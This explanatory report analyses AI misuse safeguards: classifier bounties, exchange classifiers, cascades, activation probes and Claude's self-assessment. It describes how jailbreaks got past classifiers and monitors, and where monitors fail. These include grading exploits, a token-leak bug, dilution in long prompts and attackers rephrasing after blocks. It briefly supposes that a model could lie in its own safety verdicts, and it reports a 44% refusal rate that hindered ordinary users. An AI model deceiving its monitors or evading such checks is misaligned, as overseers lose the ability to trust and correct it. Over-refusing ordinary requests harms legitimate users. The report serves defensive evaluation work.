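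No submission got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The best submission got answers with similar detail to the unprotected model's on five questions, and the best participant did so on six across all their submissions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a refusal rate that high would hinder ordinary users as well as any attacker.

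Even the best submissions were weaker than their scores suggest. Many earned points for long or general answers that would not have helped anyone make a weapon, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the participants had mostly exploited the grading. The researchers traced one seemingly universal submission to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier raised a flag.

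The focus on universal jailbreaks rests on the idea that a weapon takes many steps, each of which can fail. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best participant's results suggest a 60% chance of the former and a 40% chance of the latter, so the chance of completing a step is

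0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

With the classifiers, a ten-step process succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with 60% with an unprotected model. For 50 steps, the researchers estimate that the classifiers cut the chance of success about 100,000-fold. This assumes that nobody retries a failed step. The researchers acknowledge that people can retry, so the real reduction is probably much smaller.

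The later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, it lowered the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more compute than the unprotected model and refused an additional 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19, an increase that Anthropic says was not statistically significant.

The narrow scope helps explain the low refusal rate. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improvements to the wider CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on live traffic was about 1.74%. Chemistry users were also blocked more often than average. Of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations, the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model itself had not refused.

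The same paper compares the trained classifiers with prompted judges, the kind of simple scaffolding that had looked promising in BELLS. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an instruction of several hundred words, and tested the instruction alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks than any of these judges, while adding fewer refusals and costing less to run. The test probably favours the trained classifiers somewhat, because the same team designed both the training examples and the attacks. However, 5,681 of the attacks used methods that the team had kept out of the training data.

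Both classifiers seem to contribute. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts from the bounty and found that 14% succeeded against the model's refusal training alone, 2% after they added the input classifier, and 0.5% after they added the output classifier as well. Even a model without any safety training gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16% of these prompts, because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers.

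In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version meant to block chemical weapons questions to the public for a week and challenged participants to get the model to answer eight of them. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is more help than a real attacker would have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have updated them when it noticed an attack. Even so, the challenge produced a universal jailbreak within a week, which the bounty on the stricter prototype had not done in two months.

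### Reading the request and the answer together

Attackers later exploited the fact that neither the input classifier nor the output classifier received both the request and the answer. Retraining either one on more examples would not have given it the missing text.

The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues introduced in January 2026 reads both the prompt and the model's answer. They built it without special training by letting an existing type of input classifier keep reading while the model answered.

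Paid attackers found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at about half the rate they did in the older design. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of classifying the prompt and answer together, because the exchange classifier was also larger than the old output classifier. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little. The larger classifier increased the safeguards' compute use by half. To reduce it, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage cascade, and then a version whose first stage is an activation probe.

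### What counted as a serious find

Cunningham and colleagues paid attackers to test all four systems. Participants received access to the protected model and eight CBRN questions. The top payment ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the trial.

Language models write a rubric for each question by listing the key points in answers from a model without safeguards. An attacker's answer passes if it earns at least half of that model's score on the rubric. A single attack that passes on six or more of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

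| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Cunningham and colleagues report the counts and rates but no margins of error. The intervals in the last column come from a Poisson model, in which finds occur independently and at a constant rate per query.

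### Whether the newest system is the strongest

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the cascade with a probe is the most robust of the four, and Anthropic describes it as substantially more robust than its predecessors. The counts alone don't establish this, because the interval for the cascade's single find covers most of the interval for the oldest system, whose 13 finds came from a trial three and a half times as long.

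Overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so a direct comparison is more informative. The two trials produced 14 finds, and the newest system received 22% of their queries. If both systems were equally strong, the chance that no more than one of the 14 finds would fall on the newest system is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

A result this favourable would therefore occur by chance about one time in seven. A trial as long as the oldest system's, with the same rate of finds, would have produced three or four finds and been much stronger evidence.

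There is somewhat better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. The three newer systems all do this, and attackers made 8 finds against them in 993,000 queries. If these systems were no stronger than the oldest one, a split of finds at least this favourable to them would happen about 4% or 5% of the time. The data give very little evidence about which of the three is best.

The trials also differed in ways that these calculations don't account for. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top payment and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. The higher payment and the samples should have made finds more likely. But the company also stopped charging participants' credits for queries, which may have encouraged more casual attempts and so lowered the number of finds per query. It also cut the rewards for attacks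 that worked on fewer questions, which gave people less reason to report an attack that worked on only six. Together, these changes could have raised or lowered the rate of finds. The finds also may not be independent, since someone who discovers one weakness may report several versions of it.

The time attackers needed did not rise consistently with newer systems. Four attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the unprotected model's detail, and the attackers reported spending 27 hours on average. One attack achieved the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. For the two-stage cascade, the average across all high-risk finds was 33 hours. The only high-risk find against the newest system took 30 hours and did not get answers to all eight questions.

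Cunningham and colleagues also write that no jailbreak in the cascade's trial drew answers to every question that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's. That test is harder for an attack to pass than the half-detail standard they apply to the other three systems, so an attack may still have passed on all eight questions at half detail. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty had therefore missed attacks that more skilled people could find. The same may be true of the newest system, which had the shortest trial. Government experts in Britain and the United States have also attacked various versions.

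All of these trials concerned CBRN questions, so they provide no evidence about fraud, hacking or other common misuse. Anthropic sells the product being tested, and it chose the questions, ran the trials and graded the answers. But it also published results that count against its systems, including the experts' jailbreaks.

The claimed fall in refusals needs a similar correction. Anthropic reports that the newest system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the original classifiers. The 87% is relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025, which was an increase in refused conversations in a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the older design on live traffic, and the newest system's refusal rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% they found. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused even less than the newest system,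 at 0.038% and 0.036%.

Anthropic has since moved towards grading jailbreaks by severity as well as counting them, and has published an early draft of a severity scale. The summary of the cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Getting an answer past the classifiers is of limited use if the answer is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the attacks that had beaten the older design on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with four answer options each. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would give about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

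A rubric can miss this kind of damage, because it checks whether an answer contains certain points and may give credit for them even when the rest is unusable. Some of the high-risk finds may therefore have been less dangerous than their scores imply. But Cunningham and colleagues conclude, more worryingly, that because one of the two attacks degrades the model's performance much less than the other, attackers can probably find others that degrade it even less.

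Four months later, another team at Anthropic confirmed this in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five science benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost only 7.7%. More capable models cope better with the complications that a jailbreak adds, so the accidental protection from this performance loss weakens as models improve.

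Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, and many of the rest badly degrade the model's answers. The exception is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that other researchers published earlier in 2026. Zhu and colleagues combined it with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models, and the exchange classifier then in use failed to block 92% to 100% of them. This rate counts every exchange that the classifier let through, which could include some where the model itself declined to help. The attack lowered the models' benchmark performance by less than 5%. In January, Anthropic had said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for its newest system. Zhu and colleagues describe this attack as the strongest universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards.

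The size of the loss also depends on the task. Averaged across models, jailbreaks reduced performance by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, but by 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling biology facts. In a preliminary experiment on a longer autonomous task, a selection of jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. All the benchmark questions were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar on harmful ones. They advise developers not to rely on degraded answers as a safeguard without measuring the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

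## What the extra stages cost in computing and delay

The exchange classifier did better against paid attackers than the two classifiers it replaced, but it used 50% more computing. Checks like this can be a large part of the cost of running a service. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this cost could double if a model as capable as the protected one reads every conversation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all turned to cascades to avoid that expense.

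### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let c₁ be the cost of running the first check on a request, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the share of requests that the first check escalates. The average cost per request is

cost = c₁ + f·c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

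The cascade uses 43% as much compute as running the second classifier on all requests. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute because it runs on every request. Escalating 5% of requests to the second classifier would lower the total only to 38%, so saving much more would require a first stage that uses less compute.

Cunningham and colleagues report that this cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier. By the formula, the two-stage design accounts for a factor of about 2.3, and the rest came from newer models and more efficient software. They also attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second classifier alone. Multiplied by the 2.3, that would give a factor of about 7, more than the reported 5.4, so some of these figures must be rough.

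A false alarm at the first stage only triggers an extra check, so that stage can tolerate many false alarms. Anthropic's cascade refused 0.036% of live traffic, or only about one in 280 of the exchanges that were escalated.

If the first stage misses a harmful request, the second classifier never receives it. If the first stage detects 95% of harmful requests and the second detects 95% of those it receives, the cascade detects about 90%. Even a perfect second stage would raise that only to 95%. Llama Guard 4 caught 70% of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O, so a cascade with it as the first stage could catch at most 70% of them. Anthropic therefore set its first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data, though a new kind of attack might still score below it.

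### How an activation probe works

An activation probe makes the first stage almost free, because it reuses numbers that the protected model has already produced, whereas an external classifier has to process the same text from the beginning. Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all layers into one long list. Its raw score z_t at token t is the weighted sum w · a + b, before σ turns it into a probability. During training, the researchers replace each score with the average of the latest M scores:

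z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

The window length was set to M = 16 because much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. On live traffic, the software uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it has to store only one number between tokens.

The labels pose a further difficulty. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them later turns to weapons. The label "harmful" covers the whole of that conversation, including its innocent opening. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening, because the same text appears once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the training error at each token by a weight:

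u_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

The sum runs over all scored tokens s in the exchange, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If 100 tokens have an average score of −4 and ten have a score of 3, those ten receive 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the penalty on the probe's highest scores, which is appropriate because a single flag can cut off an answer.

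The researchers compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had kept out of the training data. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. The probe outperformed the first-stage classifier from the earlier cascade and nearly matched the second-stage one, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test was also static. Alotaibi and Ahmed's much simpler probe did well in that kind of test too, then failed against adapted prompts.

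The savings in computing are enormous. A probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so for a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the cost per token is

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations

A small external model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Anthropic's production system

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for production, a probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

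final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe's score with an external classifier's lets a strong sign of misuse from one outweigh a mildly reassuring score from the other. In the earlier tests on fixed attacks, this combination worked much better than either part alone, and better than combining two external classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated. The gain applies only to exchanges that the probe escalates.

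Anthropic ran the system in the background on live traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% based on the combined score. The table shows how much computing each of Anthropic's four systems used, with the oldest set to 100.

| System | Relative computing | Share reaching a second stage | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
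| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | no second stage | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | no second stage | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

The compute formula explains the last step. When the first stage uses almost no compute, the total falls from 0.43 to 0.055 of what the second classifier uses, a factor of 7.9, and dividing 27.8 by 7.9 gives 3.5. The saving did not visibly weaken the system, since paid attackers found serious vulnerabilities in it no more often than in the earlier ones.

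These percentages are relative to the old safeguards. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that a system of the older type added 23.7% to the protected model's computing. If the version in the table added about as much, the newest safeguards add less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues also mention a 100-fold saving from using a cascade instead of running the Haiku classifier on everything, but that figure comes from a test on their own dataset. On live traffic, where the probe escalated 5.5%, the equivalent saving is about 18-fold.

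The refusal figures are harder to compare. For the older design, the 0.38% reported in 2025 is a share of conversations, while the 0.073% in the table is a share of queries in the first week on live traffic. The classifiers behind the 2025 figure also covered only chemical weapons, while those behind the later figure covered all CBRN weapons.

Any query in a conversation can be refused. If a conversation had five queries, each with an independent 0.073% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal would be 0.36%. The change of unit could therefore explain most of the gap. Before the systems went live, the researchers adjusted the thresholds to produce a rate of 0.1% on WildChat. The rates in the table also come from different periods, so the small differences between the three newer systems may partly reflect what users were asking at the time.

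### Long inputs and Google DeepMind's probes

Anthropic's researchers cut off the exchanges in their probe tests at 20,000 tokens, but users of Google's Gemini can submit about a million, such as whole code repositories. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones.

The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 10, is surrounded by 899,900 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for harmless code alone. An attention probe, which learns to give relevant tokens more weight, had a similar problem because the many irrelevant tokens together still outweighed the request.

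Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution, but then a single misleading passage anywhere in a million tokens can trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that compromises between the two. It transforms the activations at each token with a small neural network, calculates a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, and uses the highest window average as its score. Harmless text outside that window cannot dilute the score, and a single stray token has less influence on it.

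The table compares this probe with others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a prompted judge. The last column covers attacks that another Gemini model rewrote as stories.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
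| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones, mainly because the activations for long prompts do not fit into the processors' fast memory. The selected probe did nearly as well without any long prompts in its training data.

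Kramár and colleagues then built a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends it to a language model only if the score falls in between. The language model follows a written instruction, so it is a prompted judge like those in BELLS. The researchers tried eight other instructions and saw no significant improvement.

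The comparison uses a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error rate than either, but the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped. It is safer to conclude that the cascade was about as accurate as Flash and used far less computing.

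The size of the saving is less clear. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. By the formula, sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if the prompts are of similar length. The two figures may come from different settings, or the prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

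This design is weak against the story attacks because the selected probe missed twice as many as Flash did, and Flash cannot correct a miss if the probe confidently classifies the prompt as harmless. The probe did better on a collection of known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google DeepMind nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini.

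### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning check

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with fast classifiers, which check whether any part of a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of them read the model's activations, and others are updated versions of older topic classifiers. If any of them flags the content, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, works out which category of a written threat taxonomy the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks answers in the high-risk categories. The safety reasoner resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, the monitor that missed the fewest of the answered requests in Karne's experiment.

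It is easier to tell whether a text is about viruses than whether its author means harm, so a topic filter can be simple and still miss little. But it also escalates every innocent conversation on the topic. A general chat service might have few of these, but security questions could be a sizeable share of traffic on a service for programmers, which would raise f in the cost formula. Anthropic's first stage screens for harmful exchanges directly, which should keep f lower on such a service but is a harder task. A request whose wording hides its topic could get past either kind of filter.

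OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, some derived from live traffic and some synthetic, and found that the safety reasoner performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Results on such cases are weak evidence of how often the system errs in ordinary use. For biology, OpenAI also trains the model's own refusals separately from the classifiers, so the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

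For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers. If they detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs. It then either blocks or resumes the answer.

### Delay before, during and after the answer

Extra stages cost the developer money for computing and add a delay that users notice. An input check that has to finish before the model starts adds its full running time to the wait for the first word. In BELLS-O, that was typically a fraction of a second for a guard model and about a second for a general model. A developer can hide some of this delay by starting the model at the same time as the check and holding back its first words until the check finishes. If the check blocks the request, the computing used for those words is wasted.

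Checking a finished answer adds the most delay, because the user sees nothing until the model has written the whole answer and the review is complete. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes ten seconds to write a 500-token answer before the review starts. The self-review that Bayoumi and colleagues tested causes this delay, which matters less for background work such as summarising documents overnight.

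Most chat services stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. A check on a streamed answer has to assess unfinished text, keep up with the model and avoid reprocessing everything as the answer grows. Suppose an exchange classifier checks a 1,000-token answer in batches of 50, after a prompt of 1,000 tokens. If it started afresh with each batch, it would process 30,500 tokens. By storing its intermediate results, a technique called prompt caching, it processes each token only once, for a total of 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this to reduce the computing that exchange classifiers need.

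The developer must also decide whether to show text before the classifier has checked it. Showing it immediately avoids delay, but the user may read something harmful before the system stops the answer. Holding back each batch until it has been checked prevents this but delays the text. With batches of 50 tokens generated at 50 tokens a second, the delay is about a second plus the time for the check. This choice also affects how to read test results. In their comparison of probes and classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised a flag at any point in the answer, which they note may understate the attack success rate.

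A probe adds almost no delay because its input is ready as soon as the model has processed a token. In a cascade, only escalated cases wait for the second check, as when OpenAI's system pauses an answer. If 5% of answers pause for two seconds, the average delay is only a tenth of a second, but the pauses may often affect the same people, such as biologists or security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

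Extra stages also create more places for software to fail. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers worked correctly. They recommend testing the pipeline end to end.

### Who can use probes

Only someone who runs the protected model can read its activations. That includes companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own or rented hardware. A business that uses a model through another company's API normally receives only text, so it cannot add a probe, although it may benefit from one the provider has installed.

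Such a business can still put a guard model or a prompted judge around the service. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that classifiers may also be relevant to companies that configure their own deployments of a model. These companies can also build a cascade, with a small guard model in front of a larger judge. The guard model then uses a meaningful amount of computing on every request, so the computing saved will be closer to that of Anthropic's first cascade than to that of its newest system.

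A probe is specific to one model. OpenAI trains and adjusts its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between them. An external classifier can stay in place when the protected model changes, although its developer should retest it. Training a probe on short texts takes little compute, and Cunningham and colleagues found that using more than about a quarter of their examples did not improve theirs. The larger task is collecting reliably labeled examples, including harmless ones that resemble misuse and, as Google DeepMind's results suggest, test cases as long as the inputs users send.

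## Self-assessment on live traffic

Probes and small classifiers need little compute, but they are less capable than the model they protect. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes self-assessment, an Anthropic method that uses the large model's own judgement with similarly little compute. Claude gives a short safety verdict on a conversation it has just taken part in. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026.

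In BELLS, Mariaccia and colleagues noticed that models often answer requests they themselves classify as harmful. Of all deployed systems, Anthropic's comes closest to the paper's suggestion, but Anthropic uses the verdicts mainly to alert its staff afterwards, and the user still receives the answer.

### How Claude assesses a conversation

After each answer, software adds a short instruction that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. "Potentially harmful" includes anything that may break Anthropic's usage policy, so the method covers far more than the weapons questions that Anthropic's paid attackers worked on.

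Much of the public detail comes from a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). According to the summary, users cannot see the instruction or the verdict, and neither stays in the conversation when the user sends another message.

The method takes little compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. The server keeps the intermediate results in the KV cache, and if the instruction arrives while they are still there, Claude only has to process the instruction and write the verdict. Exchange classifiers rely on the same kind of saving.

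Suppose a conversation has ten turns of 1,000 tokens each, and each assessment takes 80 tokens. Self-assessment then processes 800 extra tokens. A separate model that reread the whole conversation after every turn would process 55,000, or 10,000 if it cached the earlier turns. It would also have to read whatever rules it applies. If the separate model is small, the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens, because the 800 tokens go through the large model.

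凤凰网 reports that self-assessment added less than 2% to computing, measured on live traffic, with about ten tokens of output per verdict. Ten tokens is too short for a full sentence of explanation, so that count probably covers only the coded parts. An extra 2% is far less than Anthropic's first classifiers added, but probably more than its newest cascade adds. The advantage of self-assessment is that the most capable model available checks every conversation for every kind of harm.

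Claude needs training to do this well. According to 凤凰网, in the first stage a stronger model called Claude Mythos Preview reads the full safety rules and writes example verdicts, which Claude learns to imitate. Because the training error is calculated only on the tokens of the verdict, Claude learns to judge the harmful conversations in the examples without learning to imitate them.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Claude writes verdicts in simulated conversations and receives a score for each. The score depends on the format, whether Claude flagged the conversation correctly, the category and subcategory of harm, whether it recorded its own refusal correctly, and how close its priority rating is to the teacher's.

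This makes self-assessment more than the simple scaffolding Mariaccia and colleagues had in mind. A developer who only added a similar instruction to a model not trained for self-assessment might get much worse verdicts.

### What the 78% measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues report both figures at a false-positive rate of 1%. Self-assessment therefore caught fewer than 78% of the lower-priority conversations. If a fifth of the conversations were high-priority, for example, it caught about 74% of the rest.

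These percentages measure agreement with another model, which can itself be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are truly harmful, and the reference classifier flags 80 of them along with 20 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78 of the 100 conversations that the reference flagged, and 1% of the other 9,900. With this 78% agreement rate, it could have caught anywhere from 58 to 98 of the harmful conversations. It caught 58 if it repeated all 20 of the reference's false positives and flagged none of the 20 harmful conversations that the reference missed, and 98 if it repeated none of the false positives and flagged all 20 of the missed conversations.

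The lower part of that range is more likely if the two models tend to miss the same things. According to 凤凰网, one of the method's limitations is that Claude learns its verdicts from a teacher, so it will probably miss what the teacher doesn't recognise. If the reference classifier runs on the teacher or a closely related model, those misses would not lower the score.

Karne found that two separately trained models share a blind spot for indirectly worded requests. The guard model Qwen3Guard flagged only 26% of the indirectly worded requests that Gemma answered. When Karne left the text unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between an indirect and a direct wording, the guard model flagged all of them. Explicit wording therefore strongly affected Qwen3Guard's verdicts, and it also affected Gemma's willingness to answer. Claude and its reference classifier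 might both be less alert to politely worded requests, but nobody has published that test for them.

Self-assessment records a harmful request whether or not Claude refused it, so the 78% presumably includes conversations in which Claude declined to help. If Claude, like the monitors in Karne's experiment, does better on refused requests than on answered ones, its detection rate on conversations where it gave harmful help is below 78%. Verdicts on refused requests still have some value, because staff can use them to spot accounts that repeatedly make harmful requests.

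The estimate would be better if people labeled a random sample of conversations, including some that neither model had flagged. But this would take a lot of work. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to find 100 harmful ones.

### Larger models and unfamiliar harms

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-assessment will improve as Anthropic's models do, because the model that had the conversation also judges it. The supporting test compared models of four sizes, not successive generations. 凤凰网 reports that the smallest model caught about 16% of the violations and the largest 96%, both at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 96% is well above the result for Fable 5, so the two tests probably used different conversations.

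A rise from 16% to 96% is too large to dismiss, but measuring it by agreement with a strong reference classifier may exaggerate it slightly. A larger model resembles the classifier more closely, so it may also share some of the classifier's mistakes.

The same trend is a problem for services that use small models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos model. If the smaller of these models judge their own conversations less well, self-assessment will be weaker on models that people are known to misuse. A developer could have a larger model review those conversations, but would lose the saving from the cache.

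Anthropic also tested whether Claude could detect types of harm left out of its assessment training. The researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud, and 凤凰网 reports that detection of the missing category hardly fell, staying at 80% to 90% or higher for fraud. A probe trained on fixed labels would probably do worse. The test is easier than it sounds, because Claude had already been trained on a great deal of text about fraud long before it was trained to write verdicts. A form of misuse that nobody has described yet would be a harder test.

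### Judging from inside the conversation

Self-assessment takes place in the same context as the conversation. Bayoumi and colleagues instead had small models review their own answers with everything the attacker had written removed. A separate classifier can also read the whole exchange. These arrangements differ in what they cost to run, what information the reviewer has, and how far the attacker's text can influence the verdict.

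| Review | Information available | Text to process | Exposure to the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The whole conversation | A short instruction | Full, and the model may already have complied |
| Fresh review of the answer alone | Only the answer | The answer | Only what the answer repeats |
| Separate classifier on the exchange | The request and the answer | All of it, at least once | Full, but the classifier has not agreed to help |

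Seeing the whole conversation helps a reviewer most when no single message looks harmful. For example, a script that sends messages to a list of phone numbers could belong to a dentist or a fraudster, and only the earlier turns may show which.

A jailbreak that gets Claude to help may also get it to judge that helping was fine. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. O'Shei argues that small moderation models may reason less well but are isolated from whatever got the main model to cooperate. A classifier that reads the full exchange is only partly isolated, because it also reads the attacker's text. But the attacker then has to find one text that works on two different models.

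Khullar and colleagues found that a model may judge its own answers leniently even without an attacker. Training on a teacher's verdicts should correct some of this, because the teacher did not write the answers it judges. The high agreement on Fable 5 suggests that this leniency is not severe in ordinary traffic, though such traffic contains few skilled jailbreaks.

Anthropic's one published figure for attacks is much less encouraging. According to 凤凰网, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54% in a test that used self-assessment to block answers, so about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. The explanation given is that attackers can learn from a block which wording triggered the check, then rephrase and try again.

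Feedback of this kind may not be the whole explanation. When Bayoumi and colleagues hid a model's replies from their attacker, the attacker did only slightly worse, though it still knew which attempts had failed. The attacks on Claude may also have distorted its verdict directly, as O'Shei fears. Keeping the verdicts secret solves much of the problem if feedback is the cause, but not if the jailbreak distorts the verdict, because then the secret verdict is wrong too and staff never hear about the conversation.

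凤凰网 also reports that a model which had learned to deceive in its answers could lie in its verdicts too, though this limitation matters less for misuse by users.

### Flagging for later action

Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background because it gave poor results when used for blocking. According to 凤凰网, software groups the day's flags by customer organisation every night, and accounts with several high-risk flags go to the safety team. Users don't see the flags, so they can't use them to improve their next attempt. If Anthropic later closes an account, the user learns that the activity was detected, but not which message revealed it.

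Grouping flags by account also makes a false-positive rate of 1% manageable. On a service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, 1,000 of them harmful, self-assessment would produce about 780 correct flags and almost 10,000 wrong ones, far too many for people to read. Staff could instead review only accounts with at least three flags in a day. If each account has 20 conversations a day and wrong flags are independent, a harmless account would reach three flags about once in 1,000 days. An account with five harmful conversations that day would reach three about 93% of the time.

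An account with a single harmful conversation would reach three flags only about 1% of the time. A priority score can help, since staff could look at any very urgent case however few flags the account has. Users who spread their requests over many accounts would also stay below the threshold, unless Anthropic can connect the accounts.

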